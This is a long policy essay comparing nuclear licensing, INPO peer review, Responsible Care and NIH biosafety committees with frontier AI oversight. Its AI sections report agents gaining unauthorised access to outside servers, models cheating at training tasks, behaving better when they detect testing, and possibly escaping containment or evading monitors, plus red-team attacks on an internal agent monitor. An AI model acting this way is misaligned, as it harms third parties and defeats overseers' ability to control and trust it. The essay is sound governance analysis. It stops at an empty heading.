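Critics have long blamed licensing for the price of nuclear power. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on the application for its first design. Applicants also pay for the time officials spend on their reviews, because the NRC has to recover about $819.4 million of its 2026 budget from licensing, inspection and annual fees. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), the NRC itself says that hearings often took years.

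The usual reply, which is mostly right, is that reactors run into trouble during construction rather than licensing. The owners of the two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, applied for a combined licence in 2008 and received it in 2012. The first of the two did not start commercial operation until 2023, after the designer had gone bankrupt, and the project cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate. NuScale got its design approved, but its first customers cancelled their project in 2023 because the expected price of the electricity had risen too far. Some construction delay is still regulatory, because a licence fixes many details of the design and a builder who wants to change them may have to stop and ask permission. I still expect faster licensing to save years of paperwork without making reactors cheap.

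Congress passed the ADVANCE Act in 2024, which lowered fees for developers of advanced reactors and told the NRC to license more efficiently. President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which set deadlines for licensing decisions and called for a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. By early December 2026 the reforms had got this far:

| Reform | Position |
|---|---|
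| Use of test data from government demonstration reactors | Final rule announced 22 October; guidance in effect since 23 November |
| Time limits for contested hearings | Final rule published 3 November; applies to cases opened from 3 December |
| Broad rewrite of reactor licensing and oversight rules | Proposed in September |

National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls the hearing rule the most significant change to the NRC's procedures since 2004. Most new reactors will get an 18-month hearing schedule, while simpler cases will get 12 or six months. Hearings will now start soon after the judges accept a dispute, without waiting for the NRC's engineers to finish their review. This saves time, but opponents may have to argue about an unfinished safety review. The NRC dropped a proposal to stop non-lawyers from representing organisations at hearings.

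The NRC describes its rule on test data as an additional way for applicants to show that their designs perform the necessary safety functions, using earlier approvals from the Department of Energy or the Department of War. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that applicants must still identify differences between the demonstration reactor and the commercial one. Supporters told the NRC that the traditional route was slow and expensive. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared the rule would bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC answered that it would still review every application independently.

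Whether the NRC can do so depends on its staff. FedScoop reports that unusually many staff are leaving and that a White House budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the NRC was losing its most experienced people and would replace them with "interns and fellows". In November, the NRC also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

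Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the executive order directs the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. Congress separated promotion from regulation in 1974 because the Atomic Energy Commission, which did both, had promoted nuclear power at the expense of safety. A government can reasonably want more reactors and have a body other than the regulator promote them.

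### Proving that an AI model is safe to train

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat the NRC as a possible blueprint. One proposal is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that its activities keep certain risks below limits fixed in advance. Others call for a single outside regulator with deep technical knowledge and visibility into development and testing as well as release.

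In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) study seven American compliance regimes, including the nuclear one, and outline a similar system for security against theft and misuse. A company would register its model, get a risk grade and submit a security plan for approval. Government inspectors would visit in person and try to break into the company's systems, and the regulator could suspend operations. The researchers expect this option to provide the most security and to cost the industry the most.

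A licence for an AI model would have to be timed differently from a reactor licence, because a model can do damage before it is finished, whereas a half-built reactor has no fuel and cannot melt down. This is a particular risk during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, because many of these tasks involve running software. The equivalent of the check before fuel loading therefore belongs before this stage.

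OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star". It doubts that a safety case for AI can be as rigorous as one for nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

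The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the suggested precautions. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating at its tasks, attack their own containment systems to find gaps, and store records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A monitoring system should alert a person and pause the run automatically before harm occurs. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi was unsure these measures would be enough but thought full adoption would put the industry "miles ahead" of its current practice.

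By November OpenAI said it was using safety cases. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to escape. The company's own safety group may review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI therefore writes, checks and approves its own safety case, whereas at a reactor the NRC does the checking and approving.

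An outside regulator judging such a case would not have failure rates like those for diesel generators. But AI developers can repeat a test cheaply and gather evidence faster than any reactor operator could. Anthropic's review found three incidents of unauthorised access in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If a developer ran a containment test 30,000 times without an escape, it could be 95 percent confident that the true rate under those conditions was below one in 10,000.

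A failure rate measured under those conditions may not apply to the next model, which will have different abilities. Some models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, which is why OpenAI wants developers to track this. And the separate safeguards may share a cause of failure, like the two generators in a flood. A model that can escape its sealed test environment may also be able to evade the system that monitors it, in which case multiplying the two failure rates gives a figure that is far too low.

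I therefore think a regulator should not ask AI companies for a single risk estimate, such as one in 10,000, at least for now. Any figure they produced would mostly reflect their assumptions. A regulator can still license without one, as the AEC did for two decades by relying on fixed rules and multiple barriers. An AI regulator could require companies to train models without live internet access, keep records that cannot be altered, install and test an automatic pause, and have outsiders check each of these measures. But fixed rules can also rest on doubtful assumptions. The AEC's rules assumed that emergency cooling would work, and it had licensed many reactors before the Idaho test raised doubts.

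A safety case must also specify where the system will operate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties the argument to deployment "in a given context". A reactor stays on the site its licence covers, but a general-purpose model has no single context once the public can use it. A safety case for a training run in a sealed environment is therefore a much more realistic demand than one for every use after release.

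### A liability pool for AI companies

Some researchers want to copy Price-Anderson as well. Hatz describes work on making AI developers liable for catastrophes up to a limit, with compulsory insurance and government help above that limit. aashishreddy proposes a similar structure in which insurers would assess the whole company, including its monitoring and internal governance.

An AI pool would have far fewer members. To raise the $15 billion that reactor owners would contribute, six AI companies would each have to promise $2.5 billion. The largest could pay, but the bill might bankrupt smaller ones. Equal shares per reactor also make rough sense because large reactors are fairly alike, whereas AI companies vary enormously in size and in the danger of what they build.

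Insurers would normally correct for this by charging risky companies more. But as aashishreddy points out, they have no historical rate of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and AI systems change quickly. Insurers could start with smaller losses for which records are beginning to accumulate, such as the cost of cleaning up after an agent breaks into another company's servers. Those records would not help them much in estimating the chance of a pandemic that began with a model's advice.

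He argues that without a government backstop, companies would have too little reason to prevent harms large enough to bankrupt them. I don't think the backstop solves this. A company that can lose at most $2.5 billion has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $20 billion or $2 trillion, whether the limit comes from bankruptcy or from an Act of Congress. The backstop is valuable because it compensates victims, but the pressure to prevent the worst cases has to come from inspectors who can stop the work.

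The other difficulty would be proving causation. According to aashishreddy, Price-Anderson works because there is a clear chain from reactor failure to harm. That chain is clear for a family's hotel bill during an evacuation, but much less so for cancer, which has many causes. After Three Mile Island, a federal judge dismissed the cancer claims of some 2,000 people because they lacked evidence of a large enough radiation dose. When a company gives up its legal defences, victims don't have to prove it was careless, but they still have to show that the accident caused their injuries.

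For AI, the difficulty depends on the kind of harm. When a company's own agent breaks into someone's computers, the company's records can show what happened. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its agents within days of the public disclosure. But victims who never noticed the intrusion, as in at least two of Anthropic's three incidents, may have no evidence of their own. A pool could cover such intrusions if the law required developers to keep unalterable records and presumed them responsible when the records were missing.

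Causation is harder to prove when a terrorist gets advice from a model. He may also have used textbooks, other models and a skilled friend, and a court would have to decide how much difference each made. If he ran a freely downloadable model on his own computer, the developer would have no record of the conversation. Aashishreddy suggests legal presumptions here too, but presuming that a model caused an attack because the attacker used it would make developers pay for many crimes that would have happened anyway.

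A shared liability scheme for AI would also need compulsory membership. Reactor owners take part in the Price-Anderson scheme because they cannot run a reactor without its cover, and the NRC can take away their licence if the cover lapses. AI developers have no federal licence to lose, and Congress has not passed any of the bills that would create one. A voluntary pool would probably attract the careful companies first, and they would have good reason to refuse to help pay for damage caused by the others.

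## The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations: reactor operators inspect one another

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 convinced the owners of American reactors that one badly run plant could ruin them all. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that sends experts from one company's reactors to inspect another's. These peer evaluations run alongside the NRC's inspections, and several writers now want frontier AI developers to inspect one another in the same way.

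### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor on Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. The reactor shut itself down within seconds. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments led them to believe that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

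The containment building held and the public received very little radiation, but about 140,000 people left the area. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear power fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent in 1979.

President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician who was president of Dartmouth College. That October, the commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the event minor if people had not made it worse. It blamed poor training, badly designed control rooms, and an NRC that paid too much attention to equipment and too little to the people running it. It also found that the industry had missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was at low power,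 and they caught the mistake in time. The firm that had designed both reactors did not alert its other customers before the accident, though one of its engineers had urged it to.

Kemeny's commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities had already started planning INPO, largely out of self-interest. The clean-up at Three Mile Island eventually cost about $1 billion, while the plant had $300 million of property insurance, and the NRC held up new licences for months. A company with a spotless record could suffer badly for another company's mistake, which is why the political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*.

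### How an evaluation works

INPO normally evaluates each plant about every two years. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A team of perhaps 15 to 20 people arrives for about two weeks. Some are INPO staff, and others are peer evaluators, who do similar jobs at other companies' plants.
2. The team watches people work in the control room, in maintenance and in radiation protection. It compares what it sees with written performance objectives and drafts findings and recommendations.
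3. The team presents its findings to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. Before one such meeting in 1986, INPO's president sent the chief executive extracts from the team's notes, with recurring problems marked in the margin.
4. INPO gives the plant a confidential grade from 1, the best, to 5. Plants with poor grades get extra visits to check on their progress.
5. The chief executives of all the member companies learn one another's grades at a closed annual meeting.

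Rees attributed much of INPO's influence to the annual meeting. A chief executive can dismiss a regulator as ignorant of the business, but he would find it harder to dismiss people who run reactors themselves and whose companies would suffer from an accident at his plant.

Poor grades can also raise a utility's insurance premiums. The utilities jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which pays for damage to their own plants and for replacement electricity during long outages. (The Price-Anderson scheme covers damage to the public.) The insurer sees INPO's reports and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

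The public sees neither the grades nor the reports. INPO argues that plant staff speak more frankly when their comments stay confidential, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold INPO documents from a campaign group. This secrecy also means that people who live beside a plant with a grade of 5 have no way of knowing its grade.

### Peach Bottom

Secrecy also makes INPO hard to judge from outside, but one case is well documented. On 11 January 1988 Zack Pate, INPO's president, wrote to a committee of directors at Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC and wrote that it raised "no new substantive issues".

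Pate's letter describes three years of failed persuasion. In December 1984 an INPO team found that performance was declining and told the chief executive. A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest grade, a 5, and the executives were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent a special letter about their reaction. Pate went to Philadelphia in April 1986 to speak to them privately. That October, after finding some improvement, INPO raised the grade to 4.

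Less than six months later, the NRC shut the plant because operators had been sleeping on shift. Neither INPO's visitors nor the NRC's resident inspectors had exposed this. In late 1986 the company had hired six engineers from General Electric and assigned them to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to the company's management without success, then went to the NRC.

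The shutdown did not immediately change the executives' minds. INPO assembled a panel of five industry advisers at the company's request, but the company sent its recovery plan to the NRC without properly consulting them. In August 1987 Pate told the directors' committee that head office had not changed its fundamental approach. In September the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, gave the executives what a spokesman called "the strongest tongue-lashing" he had ever heard from Zech, according to Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO evaluated the plant again that month and put it back in the lowest category. When the team presented its findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

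INPO could not compel the company to open its files either. In December the company refused to show it the records of an internal investigation into the sleeping. Pate telephoned and argued that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts, and the company let one INPO manager read the material at head office. The manager found seven inches of interview records with no written analysis. Witnesses described an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

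Pate told the directors that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and that head office was responsible. He wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their posts, while nobody in the corporate organisation seemed to have faced any consequences. The reorganisation had left most of the same managers in the important jobs. He asked the company to give the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's chairman.

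Austin resigned on 3 February 1988, after the letter became public, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a local campaign group. The chief executive, James Everett, retired within months. According to an NRC assessment, the company submitted a comprehensive response, including new managers, only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". The NRC allowed a restart in April 1989. *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that the shutdown had by then cost the company about $250 million, or roughly $10 million a month.

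So the peers probably helped force out the management. But INPO had made much the same complaints in 1985, when the plant was running and earning money, and the executives had kept their jobs. By 1988 they could not restart the reactors without the NRC's consent. Pate's letter gave the directors a detailed case, from people who knew how to run reactors, for replacing the executives. The directors probably would not have acted on it so quickly if the plant had still been producing electricity.

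### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried self-regulation without an equivalent of the NRC to back it up. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care and required all its members to join. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices for areas such as pollution, emergency planning and worker safety.

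The codes required companies to set up programmes but set no targets for results. A member had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but could decide how much to cut. Each year it assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by the late 1990s it had never done so.

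*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members had cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used federal records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities that belonged to about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

A fair comparison had to allow for what each plant released and for its size and products. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit:

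expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

Here size is the number of employees, and a, b and c are the values that best fit the plants in that branch. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus this expected amount, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by size. A firm whose score fell from one year to the next had improved relative to similar firms.

Members were dirtier than comparable non-members to begin with, and in the main analysis they improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant under a stricter method that compares each firm with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left the programme during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to claim that the programme slowed its members' improvement, but they are fairly confident that it did not speed it up. The industry as a whole cut its weighted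 emissions by nearly half. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at about the same pace as before.

The study's models explain little of the variation between firms, and members may simply have reported their emissions more honestly. The study also measures pollution, so it cannot show whether the programme prevented accidents. Still, the result fits a worry about clubs with no penalties. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies three problems: poor performers join to borrow the club's good name, members sign up without doing the work, and firms benefit from other people's efforts without contributing.

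INPO avoided some of this by sending people to inspect the plants. Its grades also let every chief executive see which company was letting the others down. But King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, point out other differences between the two industries: nuclear power had fewer companies, regulation had reduced the competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility with a local monopoly loses nothing by teaching another utility how to run a reactor. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, though at Peach Bottom the inspections and grades were not enough until the NRC closed the plant.

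The chemical industry later adopted some of the measures it had lacked. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that Responsible Care had a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited his work with Lenox for helping to improve Responsible Care. He adds that effective programmes use pressure from outside groups, or the threat of government regulation, to discipline their members.

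### An INPO for AI

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that AI companies should build their own version of INPO. He discloses that he sits on the institute's independent advisory board, so he knows it well but is not a neutral judge of it. His best point is that inspectors who don't know what to look for can be worse than no inspectors, and that most of the people who do know work in the industry.

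He also sees that an AI version of INPO could not easily borrow staff from its members, as INPO does, because few AI companies would lend their best engineers to a rival's laboratory or let a rival's engineers into their own. Victor would instead hire engineers who worry about AI safety and pay them well. Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that companies that share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need an intermediary.

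The AI industry already has a body that could take on INPO's role. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on safety practices, and its members have agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. INPO similarly circulates lessons from one plant to the rest, a practice that might have prevented the Three Mile Island accident. But the Forum's founders did not set it up to inspect or grade its members, which makes it closer in this respect to early Responsible Care.

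AI companies have tried something closer to peer evaluation at least once. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models and published the results. Neither company inspected the other's laboratory, so they could not have found an unsafe test environment.

### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would match that commitment.

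Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluators on 15 October: six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture.

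METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) explains that Anthropic may require METR to remove a few predefined categories of information, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish them.

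METR was willing to criticize Anthropic publicly before it had desks at the company. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report on the danger of AI systems automating AI research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the survey's sample size and wording made it weak evidence about overall risk. An INPO team would have given such criticism to the chief executive in private. Since the October announcement, METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

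Victor thinks embedded evaluators lack the independence they need. METR is arguably more independent financially than INPO, whose members fund it. METR's *Featured Research* page states that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it free access to their models. METR also raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But it can work inside Anthropic only for as long as Anthropic allows.

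Anthropic's conditions for an outside evaluator include expertise, adequate access, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence. Anthropic also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* reports that the two companies each plan to invest at least $1 billion over five years in a partnership to expand independent assessment. It is hard to see how Accenture could meet the independence condition when assessing its own partner.

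Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell objects that banks get whole teams with decades of established practice, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. INPO, by comparison, has several hundred staff for fewer than 100 reactors. Bank examiners also work for a government agency with legal powers, which METR would lack even with more staff.

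Even so, a few people on site can notice things that a visiting team misses. Six General Electric engineers exposed the problems at Peach Bottom after INPO's inspectors had visited. But the engineers could call an agency that could close the plant the same day. If METR's six people saw something equally alarming, they could tell Anthropic's managers and then the public, leaving out anything in the restricted categories.

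OpenAI has so far done less in public. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. METR announced on 22 October that the pair had found several new vulnerabilities. The work was useful, but it resembles an INPO visit more than a permanent presence.

### The White House accord

The federal government's main contribution has been the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The accord therefore includes companies that had made no promise like Amodei's. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's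 board. The committee would give an auditor somebody above the chief executive to complain to, as Pate had at Philadelphia Electric. But nobody can enforce the accord in court.

| Arrangement | Access | Grading | Sanction | Backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Visiting teams watch the plant at work | Confidential grade from 1 to 5 | Pressure from other chief executives; higher insurance premiums | The NRC can close the plant |
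| Frontier Model Forum | Whatever members agree to share | None | None announced | None |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with access close to an employee's | Published reviews with no common scale | Bad publicity | None |
| White House accord | An external auditor; extent unclear | None announced | None in law | The President's displeasure |

A common grade would be fairly easy to add. Evaluators could rate every signatory on the same points, such as how secure its test environments are and how quickly it reports incidents, and the chief executives could meet once a year to see the results. A mutual insurer would be harder to create, but six large companies could afford one. The scheme would still lack a government able to intervene credibly, which the industry cannot supply. Victor says the American government seems to have lost that ability. He still wants the companies to begin without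 it, though he admits that fierce competition leaves any scheme vulnerable to a firm that refuses to take part.

Some proposals would give the government a role but leave inspections to private bodies. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine stockbrokers or bar them from the business and answers to a federal agency. Under Ball's plan, the government would authorise private bodies to certify AI companies, and a company that chose to join would receive protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. This reward might attract members without any threat. But he wants several such bodies to compete, which could let companies look for the most lenient one, and his plan relies on the government to prevent this. INPO had no rival, so Philadelphia Electric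 could not seek a better grade elsewhere during its three-year argument with the institute.

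## Biosafety levels and committees: rules attached to research money

University biologists also review the safety of one another's work, but under rules the government wrote. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, attaches the rules to its grants, and a committee at each institution applies them. In 2023 Anthropic borrowed the idea of numbered safety levels from this system for its AI models.

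### From a voluntary pause to federal rules

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked him what would happen if the bacteria got out and infected people, and he postponed the experiment.

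In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, but researchers seem to have honoured it. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated danger, but that a few experiments were too dangerous to attempt with the methods of the time. In June 1976 NIH turned this approach into detailed rules, the NIH Guidelines.

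A pause in recombinant DNA research was much easier to arrange in 1974 than a pause among AI companies would be now. Few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public funders, and hardly anyone was making money from the technique. Genentech, one of the first companies founded on it, opened in April 1976.

### What each level requires

In the current edition of the Guidelines, NIH (2024) sorts microbes into four risk groups according to how ill they make healthy adults and whether doctors can prevent or treat the illness. The four biosafety levels describe the laboratory. Each level adds to the requirements of the one below it:

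| Biosafety level | Example | Some physical requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The K-12 laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which does not make healthy people ill | A door, a sink for washing hands, benches that are easy to clean |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Self-closing doors, an eyewash station, a ventilated cabinet for work that could splash or create airborne droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inward from the corridor, exhaust air that does not return to other rooms |
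| 4 | Ebola virus | Air-supplied full-body suits or sealed glove cabinets, a chemical shower for people leaving in suits, filtered exhaust air |

The risk group and the biosafety level usually have the same number, but HIV is in risk group 3 and hospital laboratories routinely test patients' blood for it at level 2, because testing a small sample is much less dangerous than growing the virus in bulk. Someone therefore has to judge the experiment as well as the microbe, and NIH concedes that risk assessment is "ultimately a subjective process".

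### Who has to comply

An institution that takes any NIH money for recombinant or synthetic DNA research must follow the Guidelines in all its research of that kind, including projects funded by others. If it breaks them, NIH can cut off money for the project and for all the institution's other recombinant work, or require its own approval for every such project. The Guidelines do not provide for fines. A large university could lose far more in grants than it would pay in fines, so its administrators have good reason to monitor every laboratory. But NIH may hesitate to use a penalty that would also hurt hundreds of scientists who had done nothing wrong.

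A company that takes no such money does not have to follow the NIH Guidelines, though NIH encourages it to. Other laws cover some private work, such as the requirement that anyone holding the most dangerous pathogens register with the government. But no general federal law requires a private company to submit an ordinary genetic experiment to a committee.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH Guidelines binding on every laboratory within its borders, whoever paid for the research. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory there for work at what was then the third of four containment levels. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and the city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, which it later extended. The city also appointed a review board of residents who did no such research, including a nurse and a structural engineer. After months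 of testimony, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH Guidelines with some extra precautions. In February 1977 the council made these recommendations law, banned work at the highest containment level, and set up a city committee to oversee the rest.

Cambridge already had binding rules when biotechnology companies began to arrive a few years later. In 1981 the council revised the ordinance and required permits. The city became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, so the law clearly did not drive the industry out, though being near Harvard and MIT gave companies a strong reason to accept it.

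Conditions on public money would constrain frontier AI developers less than they constrain research universities. Few research universities could do without NIH funding, but AI developers are funded by investors and customers and could turn down a federal contract. A law like Cambridge's would apply to developers however they are funded, but they can train a model in another state far more easily than Harvard could have moved its biologists.

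### A proposal before the committee

Suppose a microbiologist wants to make the tuberculosis bacterium glow by adding a gene, so that she can follow an infection through a living mouse. She assesses the risk, proposes biosafety level 3 and submits her plan to the institutional biosafety committee. She must wait for the committee's approval before adding the gene.

The committee needs at least five members who together understand the technology and its dangers. At least two must represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. Because this is level 3 work, one member must be the institution's biological safety officer, who inspects the laboratories. The committee decides for itself what containment the experiment needs, then examines the rooms, procedures and staff training. It can demand a higher containment level or other changes, and refuse a plan that doesn't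 meet the Guidelines. It judges safety, so an experiment that meets the rules should pass even if it is scientifically uninteresting.

The committee has much less freedom to relax the rules. If the microbiologist wanted to use a weakened strain at level 2, NIH would have to agree. The main exception is when a researcher puts DNA from a dangerous microbe into a harmless one, in which case the committee may lower the level itself. A few experiments need federal approval from the start. The NIH director must approve any experiment that would give a microbe resistance to a medically important drug if the microbe is not known to acquire that resistance naturally.

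NIH checks the committees mostly through paperwork. Each institution sends NIH a yearly list of members with their biographies, and reports significant accidents and violations within 30 days. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a level 3 or 4 laboratory must report even a potential exposure immediately. People used to have to ask for the minutes of committee meetings, but according to the same page, committees must now post the minutes of every meeting held since 1 June 2025 on a public website.

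Critics object that most committee members are colleagues of the researchers they review. A member may not vote on her own project, but she can vote on a friend's, and that friend may soon be reviewing hers. The university, which appoints the members, also wants the grant. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group campaigning against biological weapons, asked committees across the country for their minutes and reported that some seldom or never met.

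Defenders of the committees reply that an official in Maryland cannot know whether a laboratory's ventilation works or whether its new student is careless. NIH makes the same argument for keeping them, citing their "local knowledge of facilities features and personnel capacities". NIH's *ASM 2nd Meeting Summary* (2026) records a suggestion from some microbiologists to go further and give local safety officers more power in place of NIH approval for certain experiments. NIH also met Biosafety Now, which it describes as advocating stronger safety and security in pathogen research (NIH, 2026).

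Local knowledge justifies having a committee review the work, but not giving it final authority. The present rules sensibly let the committee raise a biosafety level on its own but usually require it to ask NIH before lowering one. They offer less protection when a committee initially sets the level too low, because NIH never sees most proposals.

### The rewrite of 2026

NIH is now replacing the Guidelines. It launched its Biosafety Modernization Initiative on 9 September 2025 (NIH, 2025). The rule on publishing minutes, which NIH had announced in March (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025), was already in force. The initiative's main product is a draft policy, published on 19 August 2026 (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version, so the old Guidelines will apply until at least April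 2027.

The draft would cover natural pathogens that cause human disease, whereas the present rules cover only recombinant and synthetic material. It would no longer cover genetically modified plants. It would also apply to any institution that receives NIH money for any purpose, and the institution could not conduct covered research until NIH had approved its written assurance that it would comply. Approval would last up to four years and NIH could withdraw it, which would make it close to a licence for universities.

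Institutions would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours and post all their incident reports online. They could also report near misses in confidence to a new national data centre. NIH promises not to punish anyone based on these reports unless someone caught an infection or something escaped into the environment. The nuclear industry's institute uses similar confidentiality to get plant staff to talk.

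Other changes would loosen control. A single committee member could approve some lower-risk work, such as experiments with natural microbes in risk group 2. Committees could also lower the containment for microbes in that group without asking NIH, according to the agency's comparison table (NIH, 2026). For risk groups 3 and 4, NIH would still decide the first request, and committees could then apply that decision to later work. This would let NIH concentrate on the most dangerous pathogens. The rules would still not cover companies without NIH money, but NIH has asked the public how it might encourage them to comply.

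### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

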